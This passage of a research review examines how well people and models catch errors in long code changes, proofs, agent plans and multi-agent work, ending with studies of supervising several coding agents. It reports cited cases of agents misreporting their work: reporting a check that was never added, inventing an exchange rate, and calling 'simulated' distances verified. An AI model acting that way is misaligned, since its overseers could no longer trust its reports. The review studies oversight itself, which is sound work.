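Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared 516 code reviews in which reviewers noticed a security defect with 374 in which they missed one, all from the open-source operating system Chromium OS. The number of directories a change touched was the strongest predictor of the outcome in their model, with an odds ratio of 0.76.

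The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change. If reviewers have a 60% chance of noticing a defect when a change touches one directory, the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. With an odds ratio of 0.76, a second directory lowers the odds to 1.5 × 0.76 = 1.14, a chance of 53%. If each further directory has the same effect, the chance falls to 33% at five directories.

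The 60% is only an illustration. Paul and colleagues gathered the noticed and missed defects separately, so the share of all defects that reviewers notice can't be estimated from their data. This design, called a case-control study, can still yield an odds ratio. Paul and colleagues treat 0.76 as the effect of each added directory, but their model allows that effect to vary, so the step from one directory to two may matter more or less than the step from four to five.

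The ratio of 0.76 may also partly or wholly reflect the size of a change rather than its spread. The numbers of directories, files and changed lines were so closely correlated that the researchers kept only directories in the model.

The kind of defect also strongly affected whether reviewers noticed it. They noticed all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, which a reader can often spot in a single line. But they noticed only 9 of 81 failures to check input properly, and 3 of 65 cases in which code used a resource after it had expired or been released. Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to miss defects that they could find only by running the code or understanding more of it. If widely spread changes contain more of these defects, reviewers would miss more in them even if the spread itself didn't make defects harder to notice.

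The way the researchers collected the defects may exaggerate these contrasts. They found the defects that reviewers noticed by searching review comments for keywords, including the names of several dangerous functions, and took the defects that reviewers missed from bug reports.

The experiment by Baum and colleagues gives more direct evidence that defects are harder to find when the code that reveals them is far apart. The swapped arguments are an example of what they call a delocalized defect. The call looks correct until the reviewer compares it with the function's definition in another part of the change. The step that loads the orders in the customer-records plan poses a similar problem.

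Most participants also took a working memory test, which involved remembering letters while doing arithmetic. Those with higher scores found more delocalized defects (a correlation of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement in rank) but no more of the other defects (−0.01). This fits the idea that reviewers struggle to hold separated pieces of code in mind. However, accuracy on the large changes did not drop significantly more for people with lower scores, so the drop could come from reduced effort instead of overload.

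A pull request is a change submitted for review on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Rahman, Codabux and Roy analyzed 330,343 pull requests that each changed at least two files in *Does Order Matter?* (September 2026). With each extra file, the odds that any given file received a comment fell by 8.7%. At that rate, the odds for a file in a ten-file change are about half those for a file in a two-file change.

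The same study found no steady rise in later bugs as changes touched more files. The rate was above 60% for changes to two or three files, 35% for changes to ten, and above 59% for changes to more than twenty. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. Another possibility is that small changes often come in quick succession, each fixing the one before.

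However, their measure of bugs is a poor guide to what reviewers missed. They counted a file as buggy if the next pull request to change it included a commit to that file with a word such as "bug", "fix" or "error" in its message. More than 57% of files met this test. The later fix may have concerned an old fault or one that no reviewer could have foreseen.

### Position in the reading order

Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and many reviewers follow that order. Bacchelli (2022) cites a study in which reviewers started with the first file shown in more than half of reviews, and almost 40% of their moves between files were to the next file in the list.

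In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a file's position matters by giving 106 people a change of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long. The first and last files each contained a defect, and the researchers swapped those two files for about half of the participants. One defect denied customers at membership level 2 their 10% discount. The other added two shipping surcharges to UK orders instead of one. The researchers did not tell participants about the planted defects.

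| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Double surcharge | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Moving the missing discount from the first file to the last lowered the odds of finding it by 64% and the probability by 25 percentage points. The difference for the double surcharge was smaller and could be due to chance.

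This is stronger evidence than the studies of size and spread provide, because the code and the defects stayed the same and only their position changed. Participants also kept the first file on screen longer than the last, for an average of 8.6 minutes against 6.1. About three quarters of them thought position had not affected whether they found the defects, so people may not realize that they need to compensate. Han and colleagues' model reviewers showed roughly the reverse pattern and were better at catching errors at the end of a window.

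Fregnan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 219,476 real pull requests. Files later in the list received fewer comments, even after the researchers controlled for lines changed and whether the file was a test. The correlation between position and comments was modest, at −0.20.

In the pull requests that Rahman and colleagues studied, the share of files that later had a bug fix rose from 56.7% for files listed first to 61.5% for files listed thirtieth. This is weak evidence that reviewers miss more in later files. Only very large changes have a thirtieth file, so the comparison mixes position with size. Alphabetical order also tends to put certain kinds of file, such as tests, near the end. Across all positions, files that later had a bug fix were on average less than half a place further down the list than the others, a difference of 0.04 standard deviations.

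### Splitting a change

One remedy for large changes that are hard to review is to divide them. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 12 professional developers and 16 students, who reviewed a change to a small arcade game written in Java. The change altered how one of the enemies behaved and reorganized a method that all the enemies shared. It covered about 100 lines in seven files and contained three planted defects. Half of the participants reviewed everything in one pull request, and the other half reviewed the same code in two, one for the new behavior and one for the reorganization.

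| Outcome | One pull request | Two pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found (of 42 possible) | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 853 s | 802 s | 0.66 |

Splitting the change did not help participants find more defects, finish sooner or understand its purpose better. It did seem to reduce false alarms, meaning mistaken comments. For example, one participant who saw the combined change objected that only one class used a certain method, when other classes used it too. Participants who saw the split change also looked for more context in the surrounding code.

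The reduction in false alarms rests on only seven comments, and the researchers did not correct for testing several outcomes. If the effect is real, it could matter a great deal for large plans that get a single verdict. But a reviewer can make a mistaken comment and still approve a change, and the experiment did not record whether participants would have approved it.

Both groups read the same code, so the experiment varied how the work was grouped while keeping its length fixed, which few studies of agent plans have done. However, the change was small, and splitting may help more when the combined version is too large to read carefully. Di Biase and colleagues describe an earlier study in which students completed review tasks better, in a similar amount of time, when changes were split. Neither study tested splitting as a remedy for deep plans.

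### Code written by agents

A reviewer may also need to know about code that the change does not touch. In one project, an agent edited documentation about evaluating data, and a reviewer suggested featuring a different function, which already existed in another file. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) searched 92,042 comments on agent-written pull requests and found that 6.5% named something that already existed in the project but was outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the automatic search missed many of these references.

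The odds of such a reference were 1.35 times as high for each tenfold increase in the number of code files in the project. If a project of 300 files had one in 5% of comments, a project of 3,000 files would have one in about 6.6%. The number of lines changed therefore doesn't fully measure how much a reviewer has to consider. Pull requests written by people showed a similar pattern, and Farrag found no robust difference between the two groups. The study counts only the connections that reviewers mentioned, so it can't show how many they missed.

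Agents can also produce far more code than a person can read. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes porting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising the AI model Claude ported the original's roughly 535,000 lines in 11 days. The fastest average pace in Baum and colleagues' experiment was about 20 lines a minute, on change A. Reading 535,000 lines at that pace would take about 430 hours, but 11 days contain only 264. The reader might still miss most of the defects, as the reviewers of change A did.

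One person therefore could not have checked the whole port by reading it in that time, so tests and other automatic methods had to do most of the checking. A port is well suited to automatic checking because the old program defines what the new one should do, and the same tests can often check both. A new feature has no such reference, and tests miss whatever the people who wrote them did not think to cover.

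### Is a code change like a plan tree?

Code changes and plan trees both break one purpose into parts that can look right separately but fail together. Reviewers of either have to check many parts with limited time and attention, so the findings on size and reading order probably also apply to reviewing long plans, although the exact figures will differ.

The directories in a software project also form a tree, but it shows where the files are, not which goals they serve. An agent that corrects the same misspelled name in 12 directories makes a wide change with no subgoals, while a change to a single file could carry out a deeply nested plan. Counting directories therefore measures width at best. None of these studies recorded how many levels of subgoals lay between the purpose of a change and its individual lines, so they provide no evidence about depth.

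Code reviewers also have an advantage over people who review plans in advance, because the code already exists and they can run it. They can usually read the files in any order, so a review tool could put the riskiest file first. But the steps of a plan have a meaningful order, and moving the riskiest step to the top could make it harder to see whether the earlier steps had prepared for it.

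## What does proof checking show about long chains of reasoning?

A mathematical proof resembles a plan tree more closely than a code change does. Its goal is the theorem, and mathematicians often divide a long proof into smaller results with their own proofs. Each step depends on earlier ones, so one false step can invalidate the whole proof. Errors in a proof spread upward from a false step to the results that depend on it, whereas a wrong subgoal in a plan spoils the steps below it. A theorem with a flawed proof may still be true, just as an agent can reach the right answer through faulty steps.

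### How mathematicians judge short proofs

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, watched eight mathematicians think aloud while they judged arguments about whole numbers. One argument was meant to prove that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Eight of its nine lines follow, but the fifth states that every number leaving remainder 1 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. This is false, because 9 leaves remainder 1 and its only prime factor is 3. All eight mathematicians rejected the argument.

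Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), gave the same argument and five others to 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates, with no time limit.

| Argument | Mathematicians who rejected it (of 12) | Undergraduates who rejected it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (clear mistake) | 12 | 9 |
| 4 (clear mistake) | 12 | 7 |
| 6 (clear mistake, on primes) | 12 | 10 |
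| 2 (debatable) | 5 | 7 |
| 3 (debatable) | 7 | 14 |
| 5 (debatable) | 6 | 7 |

The mathematicians caught every clear mistake, while the undergraduates caught 48%, about the same as guessing. But five mathematicians also rejected argument 2, which earlier researchers had used as an example of a valid proof. If it is valid, the mathematicians' false rejection rate on it was 42%, and J would be 0.58 for the mathematicians and 0.09 for the undergraduates. These figures depend on a single argument, which seven of Weber's eight participants accepted.

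Some of the disagreement was about standards rather than mistakes. Argument 3 starts from the fact that n × n is a multiple of 3 and concludes directly that n is too. The conclusion is correct because 3 is prime, and all eight of Weber's participants saw how to fill the gap. Five still rejected the argument, two accepted it, and one said it depended on what the student who wrote it had already learned.

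Larger studies suggest that such disputes arise only over certain kinds of argument. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 mathematicians about one calculus argument and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), more than 98% agreed on the three conventional proofs, while 62% accepted one that relied on a computer and 39% one that relied on a picture.

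In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, interviews with nine mathematicians showed that their judgments of identical arguments also changed with the supposed author. Several of Weber's participants explained that they would work hard to justify an odd step by a colleague but would assume that one by a student was wrong. A reviewer who has come to trust an agent may likewise spend more effort explaining away a strange step than testing it.

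### Reading for structure and reading line by line

A reader can check whether the parts of a proof fit together or whether each line follows from earlier ones. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) call these "zooming out" and "zooming in". Seven of Weber's eight participants began with the structure, asking which assumptions the argument made and whether they suited the method of proof. This quickly exposed the flaw in argument 4, whose second line assumes the conclusion. Before looking at any step, a reviewer of the customer-records plan could similarly ask whether moving contacts, orders and invoices would achieve the goal.

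The participants then checked individual lines, but not all of them thoroughly. In all, they met 225 assertions they could have questioned. They accepted 122 immediately, rejected 20, failed to settle 6, and accepted the other 77 after some thought. In 19 of those 77 cases, they relied only on examples. One participant tried only a = 2 before accepting the true assertion that 3^a + 1 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8 for every even a, though one example does not prove it.

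Such shortcuts add little risk of error in a short proof but could add much more in a long one. If a reader is 99% sure of each step and the doubts are independent, they should be 90% sure of a chain of ten steps but only 37% sure of a chain of 100. Weber's participants may have been more than 99% sure of each step, since they used examples where their knowledge of the subject suggested that examples were reliable.

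In Inglis and Alcock's eye-tracking study, mathematicians spent half their reading time before they first looked at a proof's last line, which complicates the idea that experts survey the whole proof first. Their eyes moved between lines about 50% more often than the undergraduates' did, mostly between neighboring lines. On the argument about primes, they went back to the previous line especially often when the next line needed a justification that the text left out. A reader can still grasp a proof's structure early without skimming ahead, because an opening such as "Suppose to the contrary" reveals the method.

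Critics replied that the proofs were too short to need skimming. Inglis and Alcock therefore recorded ten mathematicians reading research papers of 4 to 53 pages in their own fields (*Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, 2018). In an earlier survey, 92% of mathematicians had said they often skim a proof before reading it closely, but none of the ten reached the last third of a paper within the first third of the reading time. One did not understand the introduction and got little further than the first few pages.

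These readers were preparing to summarize the papers, not to check them. That may not matter much, since *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018) found almost no difference in eye movements between the two purposes. If reviewers of agent plans read the same way, they will be better able to notice a step that doesn't follow from the one before than a conflict between step 80 and step 5.

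None of these experiments can show whether people miss more errors in longer proofs, because the arguments were short and differed in subject and difficulty as well as length. Weber's longest argument was a valid proof of 20 lines. Four participants accepted it. The other four could not determine whether one of its assertions was justified, and three of them gave no verdict while one called the proof "probably valid". People who can answer "not yet sure" don't have to reject an argument because evidence is missing. Han and colleagues' model reviewers, who had to approve or reject a plan, turned missing evidence into a rejection.

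The evidence on research-length proofs comes mostly from how mathematicians work. Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 95 journal editors and studied more than 100 referee reports and letters. He concluded that peer review adds some certainty but does not guarantee that a proof is correct, and that mathematicians come to accept a result as others use it and it holds up. An agent's plan for a one-off task rarely gets such prolonged scrutiny.

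### How models grade solutions and proofs

ProcessBench, which Zheng, Zhang and colleagues released in 2024, was an early test of whether models could find the first error in a mathematical solution. For each of its 3,400 step-by-step solutions, some of which are error-free, a model must either identify the first faulty step or accept the solution. The score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed and error-free solutions, so a model that rejects everything or accepts everything scores zero.

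GPT-4o scored 79.2 out of 100 on grade-school problems and 53.5 on the hardest set, drawn from olympiad-level competitions. The reasoning model o1-mini scored 93.2 and 82.4. Both models are now obsolete, so the scores are mainly useful for showing how far accuracy fell on harder problems, and how much smaller the drop was for a model that reasoned at length. The scores don't isolate the effect of length, because harder problems also tend to need longer solutions.

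The position of the first error can lower such scores even if a model checks every step equally well. Suppose a model flags 90% of false steps and 2% of sound ones, independently. To name the first error correctly, it must flag that step without having flagged any earlier one. If the error is at step k, the chance is

0.9 × 0.98^(k−1)

which is 90% when the error is at step 1, 75% at step 10 and 41% at step 40. A benchmark would need to show a steeper fall than this before anyone could conclude that models check late steps less well.

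Competition proofs are harder to grade than numerical answers, because each step must be justified as well as true. Hard2Verify, published by Pandit and colleagues in 2025, tests this kind of grading on recent models' answers to recent, open-ended problems. Its labels took more than 500 hours of human work. The researchers evaluated 29 models, and with a few exceptions, the open-weight ones did worse than the proprietary ones. Mathematicians' disputes about argument 3 suggest caution with such labels, because a model that flags a gap may be applying a stricter standard rather than misreading the proof.

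FindTheFlaws, by Recchia and colleagues, extends the idea beyond mathematics. It collects long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, a constructed language, and experts have either confirmed each solution or marked its errors. On some of the tasks, experts outperformed the best models tested. Neither FindTheFlaws nor the other two benchmarks places the same error in a short and a long version of one solution, so all three leave the effect of length uncertain, as the studies of mathematicians do.

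### Writing a proof as a tree

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1995), in *How to Write a Proof*, argued that mathematicians should write proofs as numbered hierarchies instead of paragraphs. Each step has its own proof, made of smaller steps, until the smallest are obvious. The flawed argument about primes might look like this in his style, where "remainder" means the remainder after division by 4:

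```
Theorem. Infinitely many primes leave remainder 1.
Assume that only finitely many do: p1, p2, ..., pn.
Prove a contradiction.

1. Let a = (p1 × p2 × ... × pn) + 4. Then a leaves remainder 1.
   1.1 The product p1 × p2 × ... × pn leaves remainder 1.
       1.1.1 Each of p1, ..., pn leaves remainder 1, by assumption.
       1.1.2 Numbers that leave remainder 1 have a product that does too.
   1.2 Adding 4 does not change the remainder.
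2. Some prime that leaves remainder 1 divides a.
   2.1 a is a product of odd primes.
       2.1.1 a is greater than 1, so it is a product of primes.
       2.1.2 a is odd, by step 1, so none of those primes is 2.
   2.2 At least one of those primes leaves remainder 1.
       2.2.1 Otherwise they would all leave remainder 3.
       2.2.2 Numbers that leave remainder 3 have a product that does too.
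       2.2.3 Then a would leave remainder 3, contradicting step 1.
3. None of p1, ..., pn divides a.
   3.1 Each of them divides the product but not 4.
   3.2 So none of them divides the sum.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, because the list was complete.
```

The numbered steps have three levels, which is a depth of two in the terms used for plan trees. A reader who already believes step 1 can skip the four lines beneath it. The numbering also limits each step to using the assumptions in force at that point and earlier steps at the same or a higher level. Step 2.2 may use steps 1 and 2.1, but the details inside them no longer matter.

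The top level shows the assumption that the list of primes is complete and lets a reader confirm that steps 1 to 3 would yield a contradiction. The second level shows that step 2 depends on a claim about the prime factors of a. Only the third level contains the reason for that claim, in step 2.2.2. A reader can refute that step without knowing anything about a, since 3 × 3 = 9. The original argument gave no reason for the claim, so readers had less help finding the counterexample.

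Someone who reads only the four top-level steps will find a tidy argument and may miss the error in a branch they skipped. The hierarchy also doesn't reduce the total amount of reading, because this version has 17 numbered lines and the original had nine. The benefit would have to come from making each line easier to judge.

Lamport's case for this style rests on experience. He once tried to expand a half-page textbook proof for a class, and had written five pages before he realized the proof was wrong. His rule of thumb was to keep dividing steps until the smallest ones are obvious, then go one level further. He did not run an experiment comparing how many errors readers catch in the two formats. He also found the error by filling in the details himself, which is a different benefit from helping a reviewer. An agent might likewise catch some of its own mistakes if it had to justify each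 step in one more level of detail, but the extra justifications could also be false.

### When a program checks every step

A proof assistant is a program in which people or models write proofs in a formal language. A small component called the kernel checks that every step follows from fixed rules, and it rejects the proof if any step is invalid. It checks each step equally strictly, however deeply nested the step is and however long the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well, because the checker will reject any nonsense they produce and make them try again.

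Length alone therefore does not prevent checking. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of Georges Gonthier's 2005 proof of the four-color theorem, which is that any map can be colored with four colors so that neighboring regions differ. The proof is about 60,000 lines long in Rocq, a proof assistant. A person who objected to only one sound line in a thousand would raise about 60 false alarms while reading it.

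The main barrier to formally verifying software has been the effort it takes. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the correctness proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler, take eight times as many lines of code as the compiler. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs.

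Models can also translate existing proofs into a machine-checkable form. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* describes AI systems that have done this for recent prize-winning mathematics, filling in gaps that the original proofs left to the reader. Galois sells verification services, so it has an interest in promoting the method, but the proof assistant's result does not depend on who wrote the proof.

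A person must still check that the formal statement means what was intended. One result in Anthropic's project is a proof that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof does not cover programs that run several threads at once, inputs above the limit, or wrong answers that cause no crash, so a reader who remembered only that the library was "verified" would expect too much of it.

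A proven statement can also be too weak to show that the code works. Suppose an agent writes code for step 6 of the customer-records plan and proves that every order in the new system belongs to a customer there. Code that moves no orders would satisfy this statement. The reviewer needs to require further proof that every old order has exactly one counterpart in the new system, with the same contents and the right customer. The reviewer must also check the proof's assumptions, for example that the old system's export is complete.

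### Which parts of a plan could a program check?

A program can check a property of a plan if someone can state the property precisely and describe the relevant systems accurately. Only some parts of the customer-records plan meet these conditions.

| Question about the plan | What a program could check | What a person would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Are the steps in a workable order? | Every step's inputs exist before it runs | Whether the plan lists all the inputs |
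| Does the date conversion work? | Each converted date denotes the same day | Which format the old system really used |
| Are any invoices lost? | Each old invoice has one counterpart | Whether the export contained every invoice |
| Are two Maria Lopezes one customer? | The agent followed its matching rule | Whether the rule identifies people correctly |
| Should the invoices move at all? | Nothing without a formal account of the goal | What the company wants |

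The order of steps is the most promising case. Verifying plans in hierarchical task networks is hard largely because the verifier has to search for a match between the tasks and the actions. If the agent supplies the match along with the plan, a program can quickly check that each task has its action and that no action comes too early. It could then catch the error of loading orders before customers, however many branches the plan had.

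When a plan depends on observations, they limit what anyone can prove about it in advance. Before step 1 runs, a proof can establish that the agent will merge two records only if their names and dates of birth match, but not that the dates in the old system are correct. The agent could instead try to prove a conditional statement, such as "if the dates are correct, no two people's records will be merged", but even this would be false if two customers named Maria Lopez had the same date of birth.

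## What goes wrong when work is split across many branches?

More branches make a plan harder to review because there are more items to inspect, which the baseline calculated earlier already accounts for. Branches can also conflict with each other even when each is sound alone, as when the customer-records plan loads orders before the customers exist. The number of pairs that could conflict rises from three with three branches to 190 with 20.

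### Sound changes that fail together

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give a small example. Two agents start from the same program, which reads a shop's prices from a database. Agent A speeds it up by saving a copy of each price after the first lookup. A also changes the existing function for updating a price, so that it deletes the saved copy. Agent B can't see A's work and adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing them straight to the database. In the combined program, a price cut goes wrong:

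| Event | Price in the database | Saved copy | Price the program returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lookup | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Price cut through B's function | 80 | 100 | |
| Second lookup | 80 | 100 | 100 |

Both agents did reasonable work. A corrected the only function that changed prices at the time, and B's function would work if there were no saved copies. But A's change introduced a rule that anything that changes a price must also delete the saved copy, and B's function doesn't do that. A reviewer of B's change could find the fault only by knowing about A's.

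Version control software combines the two changes without warning because the agents edited different lines. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists four kinds of interference between changes: textual, syntactic, build and semantic. The price error is semantic because the combined program runs normally but gives the wrong answer.

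Xia and colleagues measured such conflicts by counting tests that passed with each change alone but failed with both. They first had agents redo 417 pairs of past changes to Django, a tool for building websites. Only one of 834 runs contained a conflict. But people had already reviewed the original changes and probably made them compatible, and the researchers kept only pairs that combined without textual conflicts.

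They then built tasks in which one agent's change altered a function that the other agent had to use. This design made conflicts almost inevitable, and they occurred in 105 of 108 runs. Neither result estimates how often agents' branches conflict in ordinary work. A short message describing the other change prevented the failure in 89 of 108 runs, but the message was a complete and accurate description of finished work, which agents working at the same time would rarely have.

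The researchers at first counted far too many conflicts in the Django pairs, partly because they had tested each change only against its own task. Some changes broke the other task's tests even without the other change. The researchers later ran every test on every branch, which separates these ordinary errors from true conflicts.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same program and let them exchange messages. Agents using the 2025 models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features. *CooperBench* also varied the number of agents on a separate set of 46 tasks.

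| Agents | Pairs of agents | Success measured | Predicted from more parts alone | Predicted with conflicts between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 68.6% | 68.6% (fitted) | 68.6% (fitted) |
| 3 | 3 | 46.5% | 57% | 46.5% (fitted) |
| 4 | 6 | 30.0% | 47% | 28% |

The predictions assume that each added agent brings one more feature. If features succeed independently, the two-agent result implies a success rate of 83% per feature, and success should fall more slowly than it did. The last column instead uses a success rate of 89% per feature and an 87% chance that any two features are compatible. Those two values were chosen to match the first two results, but they also come close to the third. With only 46 tasks, that match could be luck. Agents in larger groups also had more messages to keep track of, which could have lowered success in a similar way.

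Messages between agents reduced overlapping edits but did not significantly raise success. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and attributed 42% to agents that disregarded what a partner had told them, 32% to broken or uncheckable promises, and 26% to poor communication. One agent reported adding a check that was missing from the combined code, and a reviewer who read the agents' messages instead of the code would also have believed the report.

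Newer products do better when a main agent assigns the parts and combines the results. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had Codex rebuild whole programs with and without sub-agents. On randomly drawn tasks, sub-agents raised the average share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. Results varied widely in long runs on selected hard tasks, though each task had only one or two such runs. Sub-agents finished 16.2 points ahead of a single agent on a tool for comparing files and 20.4 points behind on a compiler, where their score had also fallen from 50.4% to 46.0%. Lyu and colleagues warn that dividing code into modules can break it where the modules depend on each other.

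None of these experiments tested a reviewer, so they show where conflicts come from but not how many a reviewer would miss. Parallel work does give a reviewer more to read, though. When Li and colleagues let three coding agents use parallel sub-agents, the agents consumed 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens, and much of that text would be in the transcripts.

### What gets lost between agents

Splitting work also creates handoffs, in which one agent passes a task or a result to another. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs from systems that depend on handoffs. Of these, 29 came from Magentic-One, seven from a mixed collection, and 59 from CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of specialists. Most of the tasks were questions that required research or calculation.

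Evidence against the error appeared in 72% of the runs, but in 60 of those runs (88%), no agent acted on it. In 41 of the 60, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on. For example, one agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

This suggests that the agents often had enough information to find the error but failed to compare that information with what they believed. The evidence may look more obvious in hindsight, though, because the language model that annotated the runs started from the fact that every run had failed. Wang and colleagues did not have people check its annotations. They also included no successful runs, so their data can't show how much sound work a reviewer would reject by acting on every apparent contradiction.

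In 44 of the runs, the annotator recorded "incorrect verification", meaning that a check passed something that was wrong. These errors arose in five ways. The table gives an invented example of each from the customer-records plan.

| Origin of the error | Runs | Example | What a reviewer should compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | 16 | The agent merges two people whose dates of birth differ | The decision and the evidence available |
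| Fabrication | 16 | The agent invents an exchange rate | The claim and its source |
| Corrupted handoff | 6 | The main agent asks a sub-agent to move the paid invoices | The sub-agent's instructions and the user's request |
| Misread observation | 4 | The agent reads 412 exported orders as 421 | The agent's statement and the tool's output |
| Defective brief | 2 | The user names the wrong old system | The request and what the user needs |

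A reviewer who sees only one branch can catch a wrong decision, a fabrication or a misread observation. A corrupted handoff is harder to catch because the sub-agent may follow its faulty instructions perfectly. A reviewer who sees only those instructions and the result would then have no reason to reject the work, even though it isn't what the user asked for. In about 20% of the CaptainAgent runs, the error entered when the manager gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task. Giving every reviewer the user's original request would make such errors easier to catch.

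Information can also be lost when sub-agents report back to the main agent. In *Springdrift* (2026), a system for running agents, sub-agents report only through the result they return. If any of a sub-agent's tools failed, the software adds a warning that the result may be unreliable. This warning is useful, but it would not appear if a sub-agent made up an exchange rate and no tool failed.

Even when agents noticed a problem, they didn't fully fix it. Magentic-One's main agent often detected that the team was stuck in a loop and made a new plan, but the new plan kept the mistaken belief that had caused the loop. Agents responded to trouble in 34 of the 95 runs, and none of the responses fully removed the error. These results are about handoffs between agents and don't show the effect of adding more branches.

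### How many robots can one person supervise?

A person could look for the evidence that agents ignore, but a person supervising several agents has to divide their attention. Robotics researchers studied this problem long before language-model agents existed. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out as the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once:

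FO = (NT + IE) / IE

NT, the neglect time, is how long a robot can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. IE, the interaction effort, is roughly how long a person must spend on the robot before leaving it again. If a robot can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, the fan-out is (12 + 3)/3 = 5, because the person has time to attend to four other robots while the first works alone.

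*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) tested a version of this formula with simulated robots that searched mazes. In the first competition, eight people each had 18 robots available. They kept an average of 1.46 robots active when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.11 when the robots could plan a route around nearby obstacles. Even with the better robots, about 13 of the 18 were idle at any time. Some were waiting for attention, while others had nothing useful left to search.

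Each robot also needed more human effort when more robots were active. In another competition, the researchers slowed down one type of robot so people could leave it alone for longer. The average number of active robots rose from 1.62 to 4.44, and the calculated effort per robot rose by 39%. Olsen and Wood attribute the increase to monitoring all the robots and recalling each one's situation when switching to it. In the example above, increasing the attention each robot needs from three minutes to 4.2 would reduce the fan-out from five to just under four.

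The robots' speed changed along with the number active, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of robots. It measured activity and effort but did not count supervisors' mistakes. It is evidence that supervising more robots takes more attention per robot, but not that supervisors miss more errors.

The formula also assumes that failures are visible. Olsen and Wood's robots stopped when they got stuck. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people also said they stepped in because a robot had stopped moving or was struggling. But an agent that invents an exchange rate keeps working and then reports success. Olsen and Goodrich recognized a milder form of this problem, in which a robot rapidly approaching its target may be heading into a dead end.

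Silent mistakes can make fan-out look far too high. Suppose a coding agent works for 60 minutes without asking for help, and its supervisor takes three minutes to read its final message. The formula gives a fan-out of (60 + 3)/3 = 21 agents. If checking the code properly takes 30 minutes, fan-out falls to three. If the agent also typically makes a serious mistake after 20 minutes, its true neglect time is 20 minutes and fan-out falls to 1.7.

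The formula also treats each robot's work as separate, so it leaves out the time needed to check whether two agents' changes conflict. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that it ignores false alarms too. These can waste time when several agents need the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes two coding agents that have both stopped to ask their supervisor a question. If one could have found its own answer, its question may delay the other unnecessarily.

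### People running several coding agents

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of supervision directly in *ParallelPilot*. They first interviewed 14 developers and researchers at their own organization, most of whom typically ran two to four coding agents at once. All 14 found coordination and monitoring a burden. Eleven divided the work so that agents would not touch each other's output. One had found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks in sequence.

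The researchers then built ParallelPilot, a tool that shows which tasks depend on each other or change the same file. It also summarizes each agent's progress and signals when an agent finishes, asks a question, reports an error or gets stuck. Sixteen developers used coding agents on two small projects in August 2026, one with the tool and one without. They had 20 minutes to complete six tasks in each project. The researchers varied which project and which condition came first.

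| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed (of 6) | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I understood dependencies" (1–7) | 3.44 | 5.50 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

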